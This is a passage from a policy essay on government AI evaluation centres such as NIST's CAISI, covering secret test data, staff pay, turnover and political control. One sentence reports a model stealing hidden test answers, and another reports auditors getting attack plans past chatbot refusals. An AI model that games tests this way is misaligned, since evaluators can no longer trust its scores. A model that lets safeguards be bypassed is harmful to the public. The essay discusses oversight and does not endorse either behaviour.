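Secret test data can keep a test useful for longer, because developers can't train their models on questions they have never seen. In July NIST announced a platform that grades models on data nobody else has (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But a model can steal hidden answers, as OpenAI's did from Hugging Face, so a person still needs to check how a model got its automatic score.

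People without special equipment can also find serious failures. In November, federal auditors at GAO reported that they had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed plans for terrorist attacks (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). Even at Astra's improved refusal rate, 8.5 percent of requests get through. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once, though a developer's monitoring might catch them first.

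For now, automation makes each expert more productive, but an office with no experts would gain little from it. Software can repeat a known test hundreds of times, but people still have to decide which dangers to test for and whether a score means what it seems to.

### Pay, turnover and political control

American agencies can sometimes pay more than the ordinary federal limit. The Institute for Progress lists special senior scientific posts at NIST and jobs outside the normal civil service rules as ways to do this. CAISI can also borrow people from universities and other agencies, though the institute considers this a stopgap. None of these options offers a salary anywhere near the millions.

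Experts who take a large pay cut to work in government usually hope to influence what it does, so they are likely to leave if nobody listens. Transformer reports that CAISSI's staff include some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. They apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the government restricted the model, but the tests seem to have had little effect on the decision, which came out of a contest between presidential advisers and business leaders.

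Hiring from AI companies also brings political trouble. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, lost the director's job within days in April, and Transformer reports that this was partly because the White House dislikes the company. A centre that can't hire from the companies will find very few people who have worked on frontier models. If it does hire from them, it needs rules about which models a new recruit may test.

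A bill before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISSI into law, making it harder for an administration to abolish it quietly. The British institute has no such protection, and a minister could change its purpose without asking Parliament. But Homeland Security's privacy office was in the law from the start and still lost much of its authority when a new secretary arrived.

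Bamberger and Mulligan recommend that privacy officers report both to the head of their department and directly to Congress. They also cite a 2007 bill that would have required the department to report the removal or transfer of its privacy officer. Congress could apply the same requirement to CAISSI's director and make the centre publish each evaluation by a fixed date, with dangerous details left out. A president could still dismiss the director or ignore the findings, but not secretly.
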